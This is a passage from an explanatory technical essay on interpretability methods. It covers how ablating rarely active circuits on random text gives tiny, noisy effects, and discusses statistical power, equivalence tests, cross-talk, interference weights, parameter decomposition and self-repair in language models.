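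This calculation assumes the researcher subtracts the two losses at each position before averaging. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because some questions are harder than others for both models, and subtracting removes that shared variation.

With the same conditional effect and noise, the required sample depends heavily on how often the circuit is active:

| Share of positions where the circuit is active | Average effect (nats) | Chance that 300 positions include none | Positions for 80% power |
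|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | under 0.1% | 73 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 5% | 970 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 74% | 27,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 97% | 2 million |

The required sample would still be large if the effect were stronger or there were no noise. Without any noise, detecting a circuit active at 0.1% of positions would take about 7,800 positions, because the sample has to contain about eight active ones. The formula is only approximate at such small counts, but a larger $d$ doesn't help if the sample contains no active positions.

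The effect is easy to see at the active positions, where it is 1 nat, or 20 times the noise of 0.05. But only about 27 of the 27,500 positions in the sample are active, and almost all the others add only noise to the average.

### Positions in the same passage

The example assumes that the positions are independent, but positions in one snippet share a topic, a language and often repeated words. A circuit that depends on any of these will tend to be active at many positions in one snippet and at none in the next. An ablation's effect at one token can also spread to later tokens through attention.

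Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. The solution is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how similar the results are within each passage. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on one such test, DROP, but by only 10% on another, RACE-H. When clustering triples the standard error, a researcher needs nine times as much data to get the precision that the ordinary formula implies.

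The loss of information can be even greater for a circuit that responds to the language of a passage. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is in German and a German circuit is active throughout each German passage. The circuit is active at 0.1% of positions, as in the example. But if a researcher samples 275 passages of 100 tokens each, or 27,500 positions, there is a 76% chance that none of the passages is German. Sampling one position per passage avoids the problem, although it requires many more passages.

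### When the sample contains no active position

When a researcher records the circuit's activity and finds it inactive throughout the sample, this limits how common the active state can be. If the circuit is active at a fraction $p$ of positions, the chance of seeing no active case among $n$ positions is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so the sample rules out frequencies above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

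For 300 positions the limit is 1%, ten times the frequency in the example. If the circuit were active at 1% of positions and raised the loss by 1 nat there, its average effect could still be 0.01 nats. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 positions with no active case.

The rule also assumes that the positions are independent. If the 300 positions come from 30 passages, and the circuit tends to be active throughout a passage or not at all, there are effectively 30 observations and the limit is about 10%.

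### A few positions can carry the whole effect

In the example, 0.1% of positions account for all of the expected effect. In real text the effect may be even more concentrated, because removing a circuit won't change the loss equally everywhere the circuit is active. The loss may hardly change where other parts of the model already favour the right token, but it may rise by several nats where the prediction depends on the circuit.

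Suppose removing the circuit raises the loss by 0.2 nats at 90% of active positions and by 8.2 nats at the other 10%. The conditional effect is still 1 nat and the average effect is still 0.001 nats. But the few very large changes increase the variance from 0.0035 to about 0.0093, so the test needs about 73,000 positions instead of 27,500. A sample of 300 positions has a 97% chance of including none of the largest changes.

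Most small samples of such data miss the extreme positions, so their average underestimates the effect. A sample that happens to include one overestimates it, possibly by a large factor. The standard error is also unreliable, because a sample without extreme positions doesn't show how much the changes vary.

The largest individual changes can show an effect that is hard to see in the average. If the noise in the original example follows a normal distribution, only about two of 27,500 positions will have changes larger than 0.2 nats by chance, so the 27 or so active positions, with changes of about 1 nat, would stand out. Real noise may also include extreme values, though, so a researcher would need to compare the largest changes with those from a matched control.

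### Changes that cancel

Dilution makes the average effect small, and positive and negative changes in a logit or in the loss can cancel, making it smaller still. Removing a path raises the loss when the path promotes the token that comes next and lowers the loss when it promotes a different token.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a measure of how much cancellation there is. For effects $I_1, I_2, \ldots$ on different prompts,

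$$\text{cancellation ratio} = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i I_i\right|}{\sum_i |I_i|}$$

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For example, if removing a component raises the loss by 0.3 nats on five prompts and lowers it by 0.2 nats on another five, the effects add up to 0.5 and their sizes add up to 2.5. The ratio is then 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8, and the average effect is only a fifth of the average size of the effects.

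Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models on the indirect object task and found that components' effects often cancelled across prompts. They therefore averaged the absolute values of the estimated effects. All their prompts came from one template with six names, so effects probably have more room to cancel in random text.

The amount of cancellation also depends on what is added up. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimated each connection's effect at each token position in a copying task. Summing these estimates with their signs gave a total only 7% to 13% smaller than summing their absolute values.

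Effects can also cancel within a single prediction, because a neuron may push the output one way directly and the opposite way through later layers. For two neurons in the largest Pythia model, Kramár and colleagues found direct effects about 5 and 12 times the size of the total effect. No measure of the final output can detect this cancellation, because the output changes very little.

### Measures that cannot cancel

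Effects at different positions can't cancel in the absolute change in the loss or in KL divergence. But random changes can't cancel either, so both measures average above zero even if the circuit has no effect of its own.

In the worked example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats produces an average absolute change of about 0.04 nats, if it follows a normal distribution. The circuit adds only 0.001 nats, so a researcher would measure about 0.041 nats, which is clearly above zero but almost entirely noise. More text would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to zero.

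KL divergence behaves similarly. For small changes in the logits, it is about half the probability-weighted variance of those changes across tokens. If an ablation shifts every logit by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence could be up to about 0.005 nats at every position, including those where the circuit has no role.

These measures therefore need a control that disturbs the model by a similar amount, and the choice of control can change the conclusion. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports that replacing a model's activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it changed the predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a completely random direction. Two other random baselines, designed to correct for treating all directions alike, generally produced a KL divergence closer to the SAE's. In layer 6, one of them nearly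 matched it, though the results varied considerably between layers.

These measures don't solve the problem of dilution, even with a good control. In the example, the control would show about 0.040 nats and the circuit about 0.041, so the difference to detect is still only 0.001 nats.

### "Not significant" and "shown to be small"

A paper might report "no significant effect" after testing 300 positions or 27,500, but the larger test rules out much smaller effects. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for telling a negligible effect from an inconclusive result.

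*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical test can confirm that an effect is exactly zero. A researcher can, however, test whether the effect is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a smallest effect of interest, below which effects count as negligible. An equivalence test then shows whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger.

The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. If the smallest effect of interest is 0.001 nats, the first null hypothesis is that the true average is 0.001 or higher, and the second is that it is −0.001 or lower. A researcher who can reject both at the 5% level can conclude that the average effect is smaller than 0.001 nats in either direction. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.001 and 0.001. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

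With the noise from the worked example, four possible results would look like this:

| Positions | Average change (nats) | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0000 | −0.0047 to 0.0047 | Inconclusive |
| 27,500 | 0.0000 | −0.0005 to 0.0005 | Smaller than 0.001 |
| 27,500 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 to 0.0016 | There is an effect, and it may exceed 0.001 |
| 1 million | 0.0003 | 0.0002 to 0.0004 | There is an effect, but it is smaller than 0.001 |

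The average is zero in the first two rows, but only the larger sample shows that the effect is small. In the last row, the effect is statistically significant but negligible by the chosen standard, which can easily happen with a very large sample.

### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the limits before running the test. Tomek and colleagues give an example from physiology that carries over well to circuits. Suppose a drug weakens muscles and a researcher suspects it does so by making them more acidic. Earlier work suggests that pH would have to change by about 0.3 units to weaken them as much as the drug does. The researcher could set the limits at ±0.1 units, and showing that the change falls within them would count against the explanation.

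For a circuit, the expected change is $p$, how often the circuit is active, times $d$, its effect when active. A researcher can measure $p$ on ordinary text and roughly estimate $d$ from curated prompts, though the effect in ordinary text may well be weaker. In the worked example, the product is 0.001 nats. If the circuit had no effect, a researcher would need about 21,400 positions to show with 80% power that the average effect is smaller than 0.001 nats. Setting the limit at a third of the expected change, as in the muscle example, would require nine times as many positions.

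A round-number limit chosen without this calculation can be far too high. Even with a limit of 0.02 nats, the copy-suppression head would count as negligible.

### Equivalence tests and rare circuits

Kramár and colleagues used a related test to check whether a fast search for important components had missed any. They looked for the lowest value that the data could rule out, rather than testing one fixed limit, and reported it as an upper bound on the effects they might have missed. Reporting such a bound for a random-text ablation would be more informative than saying that an effect was not significant.

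They warn that their test assumes roughly normal data without strong skew. A rare circuit can violate this assumption badly. Suppose the circuit in the worked example raised the loss by 8 nats where it is active, for a true average of 0.008 nats. If the limit is also 0.008, an equivalence test should wrongly declare the effect smaller than the limit at most 5% of the time. But 74% of samples of 300 contain no active position, and most of those have a narrow confidence interval around zero. The test would therefore make this error in more than half of all samples.

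Kramár and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, may be more reliable for skewed data. But it can't help when the sample has no active positions, because resampling can't add any. The researcher has to check that the sample includes enough active positions.

### Reporting what a test could have detected

Bayat Makou and colleagues give a good example of how to report a negative result. They found no reliable evidence that circuits for rare and common words compute different things, and they calculated how large a difference their test could have missed. For each model, they had 15 paired comparisons between a circuit's accuracy on its own kind of words and the other circuits' accuracy on the same words. The test had 80% power only for differences in accuracy of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

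Readers can check these figures with a one-sided version of the sample-size formula. The paired differences had standard deviations between 0.019 and 0.039, for which the formula gives 0.012 to 0.025. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the figures nominal because the 15 comparisons are not independent. The comparisons come from only three datasets, and some circuits appear in several of them.

They did the same for their comparison of the circuits' edges. With three runs per condition, the comparison had at least 89% power in four models but only 69% in the fifth, which would have needed five runs to reach 80%.

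By the same method, a random-text ablation with 300 independent positions and noise of 0.05 nats reaches 80% power only if the average effect is at least about 0.008 nats, eight times the average effect in the worked example. This threshold applies only to effects spread over many positions. If an effect is confined to one position in 1,000, most samples of 300 positions will miss it, however large it is.

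## Why is the effect not exactly zero where the circuit should be inactive?

In the last section's worked example, we assumed that removing a circuit causes small random changes in the loss even where the circuit is inactive. Whether this happens depends on the type of component and on the ablation. An inactive SAE feature contributes exactly zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. An inactive attention head may still add a constant to the residual stream, and many ablations replace that constant with a different value.

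### When the change must be exactly zero

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* includes the code for Udell's ablation. At each layer on the path, the code runs the SAE on the residual stream $x$ to get the feature activations $c$. It makes a copy, $\tilde{c}$, with the path's features set to zero, and computes a reconstruction from each version. It then adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the original residual stream:

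$$x' = x + \hat{x}(\tilde{c}) - \hat{x}(c) = x - \sum_{i \in S} c_i f_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of features removed at that layer. The SAE's error appears in both reconstructions and cancels. Suppose one number in the residual stream is 5.0, the SAE reconstructs it as 4.6, and the removed feature accounts for 0.7 of that. The reconstruction without the feature is then 3.9, and the new value is 5.0 + 3.9 − 4.6 = 4.3, which is the original minus 0.7.

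If every feature in $S$ is inactive at every position, the sum is zero and the residual stream stays the same. The parentheses path starts in layer 3. If its layer 3 feature is inactive throughout a passage, ablating it doesn't change layer 3's output, so the features in layer 4 have the same values as in the intact model. If the path's layer 4 feature is inactive too, the features in layer 5 are also unchanged, and so on up to the logits. Apart from rounding errors, the output can't change. A researcher can therefore tell from the intact model alone which passages this ablation could affect.

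This is a deduction from the code, and it implies that the noise Udell saw on random text came from features that were active somewhere in the text. They could have been active before the position where he measured the logits, because the code removes them at every position and attention can carry the change to later ones. Feature 4.7780 is active on only about one token in 2,000, but a 100-token passage has about a 5% chance of containing such a token. Among 300 passages, about 14 would contain one, or fewer if the active tokens cluster. The path's other features could be active in additional passages.

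The first token might also be responsible, though this is a guess. Many attention heads attend to it by default, so its residual stream may be unusual, and a feature that is always active there could affect every passage. Udell's controls are weak evidence of something like this. On average, at most 71 of an SAE's 24,576 features are active on a token, so an arbitrary feature has at most about a 0.3% chance of being active on a given token. Five such features would have at most about a 20% chance of being active at all on the Lisp prompt, which has about 14 tokens. Yet the controls changed the output on all three of his prompts, so at least one control feature is probably active unusually often or responds to something the prompts share, such as a first position.

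### Ablations that change an inactive component

Other ablations can change the output even where the component is inactive. The simplest case is replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction after removing a feature. In the example above, this would change 5.0 to 4.6 where the removed feature was already zero. Researchers using this method should compare the result with the full reconstruction, because a comparison with the intact model would include the SAE's error.

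The effect of ablating an attention head depends on the value that replaces its output. Suppose a head adds 2.0 in some direction when it is inactive and 5.0 when it is active. It is active at 1% of positions in random text and at every measured position in the curated prompts. Its average output is then 2.03 on random text and 5.0 on the curated prompts.

| Replacement | Change where the head is inactive | Change where it is active |
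|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| Average over random text | +0.03 | −2.97 |
| Average over the curated prompts | +3.0 | 0 |

Zero ablation removes, at every position, a constant that later layers may rely on. Replacing the head's output with its average over the curated prompts is worse for a random-text test, because it makes the head look active everywhere and so changes its output only where it was inactive. It is easy to use this average by accident, since Li and Janson define mean ablation as an average over the inputs of the task under study. For example, an average taken from sentences about people and shops could add a signal that a name should come next, even in a passage about share prices.

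Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's search for the least harmful constant, avoids much of this problem:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_A(x, a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(x, a)$ is its output when the constant $a$ replaces component $A$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. In practice, Li and Janson start from the average and adjust it by gradient descent. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input has a lower expected loss than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its expected loss is the average of theirs.

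If a component has the same output everywhere in a sample, its optimal ablation has no effect on that sample, because the search can find that output. The measured effect of an inactive head that adds a constant is then exactly zero again. The researcher has to run the search on random text, because the best constant for the curated prompts may work poorly there. Even the best constant can give later layers false information if every possible value conveys some information.

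The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. On the indirect object task, Li and Janson ranked components by how much damage each kind of ablation did, then compared these rankings with one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matching sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. So a head can look essential under zero ablation but unimportant under mean ablation. A researcher should try more than one replacement before concluding, for example, that a head drives an SAE feature.

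### Cross-talk between features

Removing an active feature can affect unrelated parts of the model. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. Each SAE has 24,576 features, so most of their directions have to overlap a little with others. A component that reads one feature therefore also picks up small amounts of others, which is called cross-talk.

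For example, suppose feature A has an activation of 10 and an unrelated neuron reads a direction that overlaps with A's by 0.1. Feature A then contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the neuron's input. If the total input is 3.5 and the neuron's threshold is 3, the neuron outputs 0.5. Removing A lowers the input to 2.5, so the output drops to zero. If the total had been 2.5 with A present, removing A would have lowered it to 1.5 and the output would have stayed at zero.

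Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, with either sign. Removing A would therefore shift a typical component's input by about 0.36. For about 5% of the next layer's 24,576 features, or more than 1,200, the shift would exceed 0.7. Most of these features would stay below their thresholds, but logits have no threshold, so nearly all of the vocabulary's roughly 50,000 logits would shift slightly, some up and some down. This would resemble the "layer of noise" that Udell described.

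Learned directions are structured, though, and the overlap between them can be helpful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a model can arrange them so that their overlap strengthens the right signal. Removing one such feature would consistently weaken related ones. Some of what looks like noise in an average over mixed text could therefore be a systematic effect on text about related topics.

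### How models respond to small disturbances

Models can partly absorb small disturbances. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the residual stream towards various directions early in a model and measured how much it changed near the end. Small rotations had little effect, but beyond a certain angle the effect grew quickly. The range of angles with little effect is called an activation plateau.

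If models perform many computations in overlapping directions, theory predicts that they should suppress cross-talk while preserving real features. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared single feature directions with mixtures of two. They derived the feature directions from pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each mixture, they fitted

$$u_1^p + u_2^p = 1$$

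where $u_1$ is the amount of disturbance along the first direction at the edge of the plateau, divided by the amount needed along that direction alone, and $u_2$ is the same for the second. If $p$ is 2, only the overall size matters, and neither direction is special. A larger $p$ means that the model tolerates mixtures better than pure features.

The fitted $p$ was about 2.3 for these feature directions across six models from different families, and about 2 for random directions. SAE directions gave values between the two. The difference is modest. If a model is equally sensitive to two features, a $p$ of 2.3 means that an even mixture of them has to be only about 5% larger than either one alone to leave the plateau. The experiments used very short prompts and mostly disturbed only the last token, so they don't show how much noise a model would absorb in a long passage.

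Because of the plateau, noise may not grow in proportion to the disturbance. One reader of Udell's post suspected that noise would build up if many circuits were removed. If the removals have independent random effects on the logits, the typical shift should grow with the square root of their number, so removing 100 circuits would cause about 10 times the shift from removing one. If the disturbances are small enough for the model to absorb, the shift might be smaller than that at first, then increase sharply once their combined effect pushes the model off the plateau.

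### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor for an ablation is the effect of an unrelated disturbance of the same size. Matched controls can measure it if they disturb the model at the same positions and by the same amount as removing the circuit does. Choosing the same number of features in the same layers is not enough, because many of those features may be inactive.

For a circuit of SAE features, a researcher could do the following:

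1. Record every position where one of the circuit's features is active, and the length of the vector that the ablation subtracts.
2. At the same positions and layers, choose other active features at random.
3. Subtract a vector of the same length in each of their directions.
4. Repeat this with many different choices and compare the circuit's effect with the resulting range.

Suppose removing the parentheses path lowers the logit of ")" by 0.5 on average where the path is active, and 95% of the controls change it by less than 0.1 in either direction. The circuit's effect is then well above the floor set by the controls. If the controls instead often change the logit by 0.5, cross-talk could explain the whole result.

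Adding a random direction is easier but tends to give too low a floor. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* reports tests on about 2 million tokens of OpenWebText that added the direction of an SAE feature that was inactive in the passage. For every SAE tested, these directions changed the output more than random ones did. Disturbances that subtracted part of the original residual stream also had larger effects than comparable ones that didn't. A fair control should therefore remove something that is present, as the ablation does.

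The curve of effect against vector length also has a plateau in that study, so doubling the length may more than double the effect. A control with vectors half as long as the circuit's could miss most of the noise.

### Connections that are the same on every input

Ablations measure what a component does on a particular sample of text. Some researchers would prefer to read a circuit from the model's weights, which are the same on every input, and transcoders were designed partly for this purpose. Like an SAE, a transcoder has features that are mostly inactive, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it replaces the layer's computation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) explains that this lets researchers separate the part of a feature's activation that depends on the input from the part that depends only on the transcoder's weights.

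Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use this idea with cross-layer transcoders. The direct connection between an earlier feature $s$ and a later feature $t$ is a single number, called a virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector that feature $s$ adds at layer $\ell$, the sum covers the layers before $t$ reads the residual stream, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The direct contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$ is the virtual weight $V_{st}$ times the activation of $s$. If $s$ is inactive, this contribution is exactly zero on any text. The virtual weight doesn't include what $s$ contributes through attention or other features, and those routes depend on the text.

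The drawback of virtual weights is that every pair of features has one, including pairs that are never active together. In an 18-layer model, one feature promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues attribute these connections to interference, the same overlap that causes cross-talk. The connections have no effect on normal text because the features they link are never active together there.

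To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by how strongly the earlier feature tends to be active when the later one is:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]} \, V_{st}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) adjusts the virtual weight between two features using averages of their activations, $a_s$ and $a_t$, over a dataset. If the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. Many more of the game feature's top connections made sense after this adjustment. But because the averages come from a particular dataset, the adjusted weights are no longer valid for every input. Some tiny virtual weights also became large because their features often occur together, and the method works poorly for connections that suppress a feature.

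Transcoders are also only approximate. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. Studies disagree about how transcoders compare with SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one study found transcoders as good or better on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while another found them worse in all six layers it tested in Gemma 2 2B. Differences in how carefully each group tuned its methods may explain the disagreement.

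### Interference weights in a trained model

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference in a model small enough that they knew which connections were real. The model had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, but the compression also forced connections between different features. When they trained a second model from a different random starting point, the real connections were positive in both models, while the others varied independently. They describe their results as very preliminary.

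An interference weight can be defined as a connection whose removal doesn't raise the loss. Removing such connections can even improve the model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns which connections to keep in the same kind of toy model, and the model with only those connections had a lower loss than the original.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then found interference weights in a transformer trained on real text. It has one layer and about 2.9 million parameters. Using a transcoder for the MLP layer, they expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. They measured two properties of a weight:

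- Its effectiveness is the KL divergence that removing the weight would cause, estimated from its effects on the logits and averaged over text.
- Its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight. A negative value means the weight is harmful.

For example, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so it is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective connections, which promote plausible endings in capitals, such as the "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE".

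Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. The most effective weights were nearly always helpful. In each group of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense because training pushes much harder to correct large harmful effects than small ones.

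Cross-talk on ordinary text should therefore usually be weak compared with a circuit's real effects, and removing it should sometimes lower the loss. A single weight often helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and Turner and colleagues needed up to a billion tokens to estimate the average effect of individual weights. A few hundred snippets would be far too few to measure effects this small. But their model is tiny and has no normalization layers, so the proportions may differ in GPT-2 small.

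Removing interference did not leave the sparse set of readable connections that Turner and colleagues had hoped for. About 48% of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. At that rate, the full set would contain more helpful weights than the original model has parameters. They suspect the solution is to choose better basic units, since filtering the same weights more precisely would probably achieve little more.

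### Training for parts that can be removed

Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's own weights into parts, and one of its training goals is for each part to have little effect where it isn't needed. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines a part's causal importance on an input by how much of it can be removed without changing the output, from 0 if all of it can be removed to 1 if none of it can. A second network learns to predict these values, and training pushes them towards zero so that each input needs as few parts as possible.

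Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each term is one part, which reads the direction $V_c$ and writes in the direction $U_c$. For every input, training scales each part by a number between its importance $g_c$ and 1. A part with an importance of 0 may therefore be removed fully, partly or not at all, while a part with an importance of 1 stays unchanged. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of these numbers.

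Testing only the removal of all unimportant parts together would be too lenient. If one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3. Under the rule about combinations, both parts therefore count as important. The rule also prevents the method from creating a separate part for every training example, because such parts would interfere with one another when left in place.

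Nobody can test every combination, so the earlier method sampled them at random. Bushnaq and colleagues also use an adversary that searches for the combination that changes the output most. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they say this seemed important for correctly identifying which parts a prediction depended on.

The decomposition has about 10,000 parts that are ever important, and an average of 205 are important at any one position. The table shows the model's loss with different parts removed.

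| Parts removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.71 |
| None (sum of the learned parts) | 2.72 |
| Unimportant parts, by random amounts | 2.84 |
| Unimportant parts, completely | 2.94 |

Removing about 98% of these parts at each position raised the loss by 0.23 nats. This increase is small for such a large removal, but it isn't zero, even though the goal of training was no effect.

The adversary found removals that changed the output much more, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps. These removals involved only parts that the method had marked as at least partly unimportant.

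Cross-talk can explain how a model can be robust to nearly all ablations and still fail badly on a few carefully chosen ones. Suppose each of 10,000 parts shifts a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. If a researcher removes parts at random, most of the shifts cancel and the logit changes by less than 1. If an adversary removes only the 5,000 parts that push the logit up, it falls by 50.

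For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every possible ablation. They accept that apparently unused parts of the model are slightly involved in its output, and suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations researchers would realistically perform. They also think their current decomposition should be more robust than it is, and are unsure whether it is robust enough for researchers to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

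In one practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a part that mattered mainly for completing emoticons, so that the model would finish them with "o". They measured the KL divergence on all tokens where this part was supposedly unimportant. The edit had some effect there, possibly because another layer uses the part's output. For comparison, they trained small updates to the same weight matrix to do the same job. An update trained on 947 examples achieved a better balance than the manual edit between producing the "o" and leaving other predictions alone, while one trained on 10 examples did worse than the manual edit on text in general. They had also picked a favourable case, because the model seemed to have a few parts used only for emoticons.

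## Can a component matter even though removing it changes nothing?

Removing a component that is active and contributes to a prediction can leave the prediction almost unchanged, usually because another part of the model compensates. An ablation can also appear to have no effect because the measure is too insensitive to detect the change. Ablating an inactive component, on the other hand, can change the output.

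### Backup heads

In the best-known case, from the indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, and its logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that directly affected the output and called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

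Wang and colleagues suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, which zeroes random activations during training and so rewards a model for coping with missing parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

One study compared each layer's direct effect on a token's logit with its total effect, which also includes the response of later layers. On 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays, the total effect was usually smaller. One would expect it to be larger, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information.

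In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text. They ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of The Pile, the dataset used to train it, and repeated the test on other models. Their measure was

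$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. For one head in Pythia-410M with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect did not clearly predict how much the logit would change when the head was removed.

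If self-repair is incomplete, the effect on random text remains but is harder to detect. In the earlier worked example, if self-repair reduced the rise in loss at active positions from 1 nat to 0.3, the test would need about 226,000 positions instead of 27,500. Self-repair is more plausible for some circuits than for others. Rushing and Nanda noticed, anecdotally, that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired.

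Measuring the direct effect avoids the problem because it leaves out the response of later layers. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, trace the indirect object circuit without ablating anything. They use a single run of the intact model to split each head's attention score into a few large parts and work out which earlier heads supplied them. The trace shows redundant paths that an ablation could miss, but it covers only attention heads and can't show whether the model would still give the right answer without a particular path.

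### The final normalization

Part of the repair needs no other component to respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale factor proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. If no later head or MLP layer responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

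$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scale factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, less than half the expected fall. Other tokens' logits grow by 2% as well, so a token with a logit of 5 gains 0.1.

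Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat the figure as rough because it covers only the tokens where the head contributes most, and because they had to cap each token's share at between 0% and 100% to get a usable average. How often the scale factor shrinks also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. Holding the scale factor at its original value during the ablation removes this source of repair.

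Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's earlier estimate, which was for whole heads on general text, because the 2026 paper studied the responses of particular components on a true-or-false task.

### Components that were already pushing back

A "backup" component is often active all along, working in the opposite direction from the component it compensates for, although the name suggests that it switches on only when the other fails. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found many neurons that behaved like the second component, and the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small does too.

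A single ablation can't distinguish such a component from a switch, because it shows the response to only one amount of damage. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the amount. In four models that judged statements true or false, they identified one or two core neurons that carried about half the effect on the verdict. They then moved each core neuron in steps from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint (0) to its value on the opposite statement (−1), and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. They fitted

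$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neuron. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight. With an own value of 0.2 and a $\gamma$ of −0.6, for example, it contributes −0.4 in the intact model, −0.1 when the signal is halved and 0.2 when the signal is gone. A switch would stay at −0.4 until the signal fell below some level.

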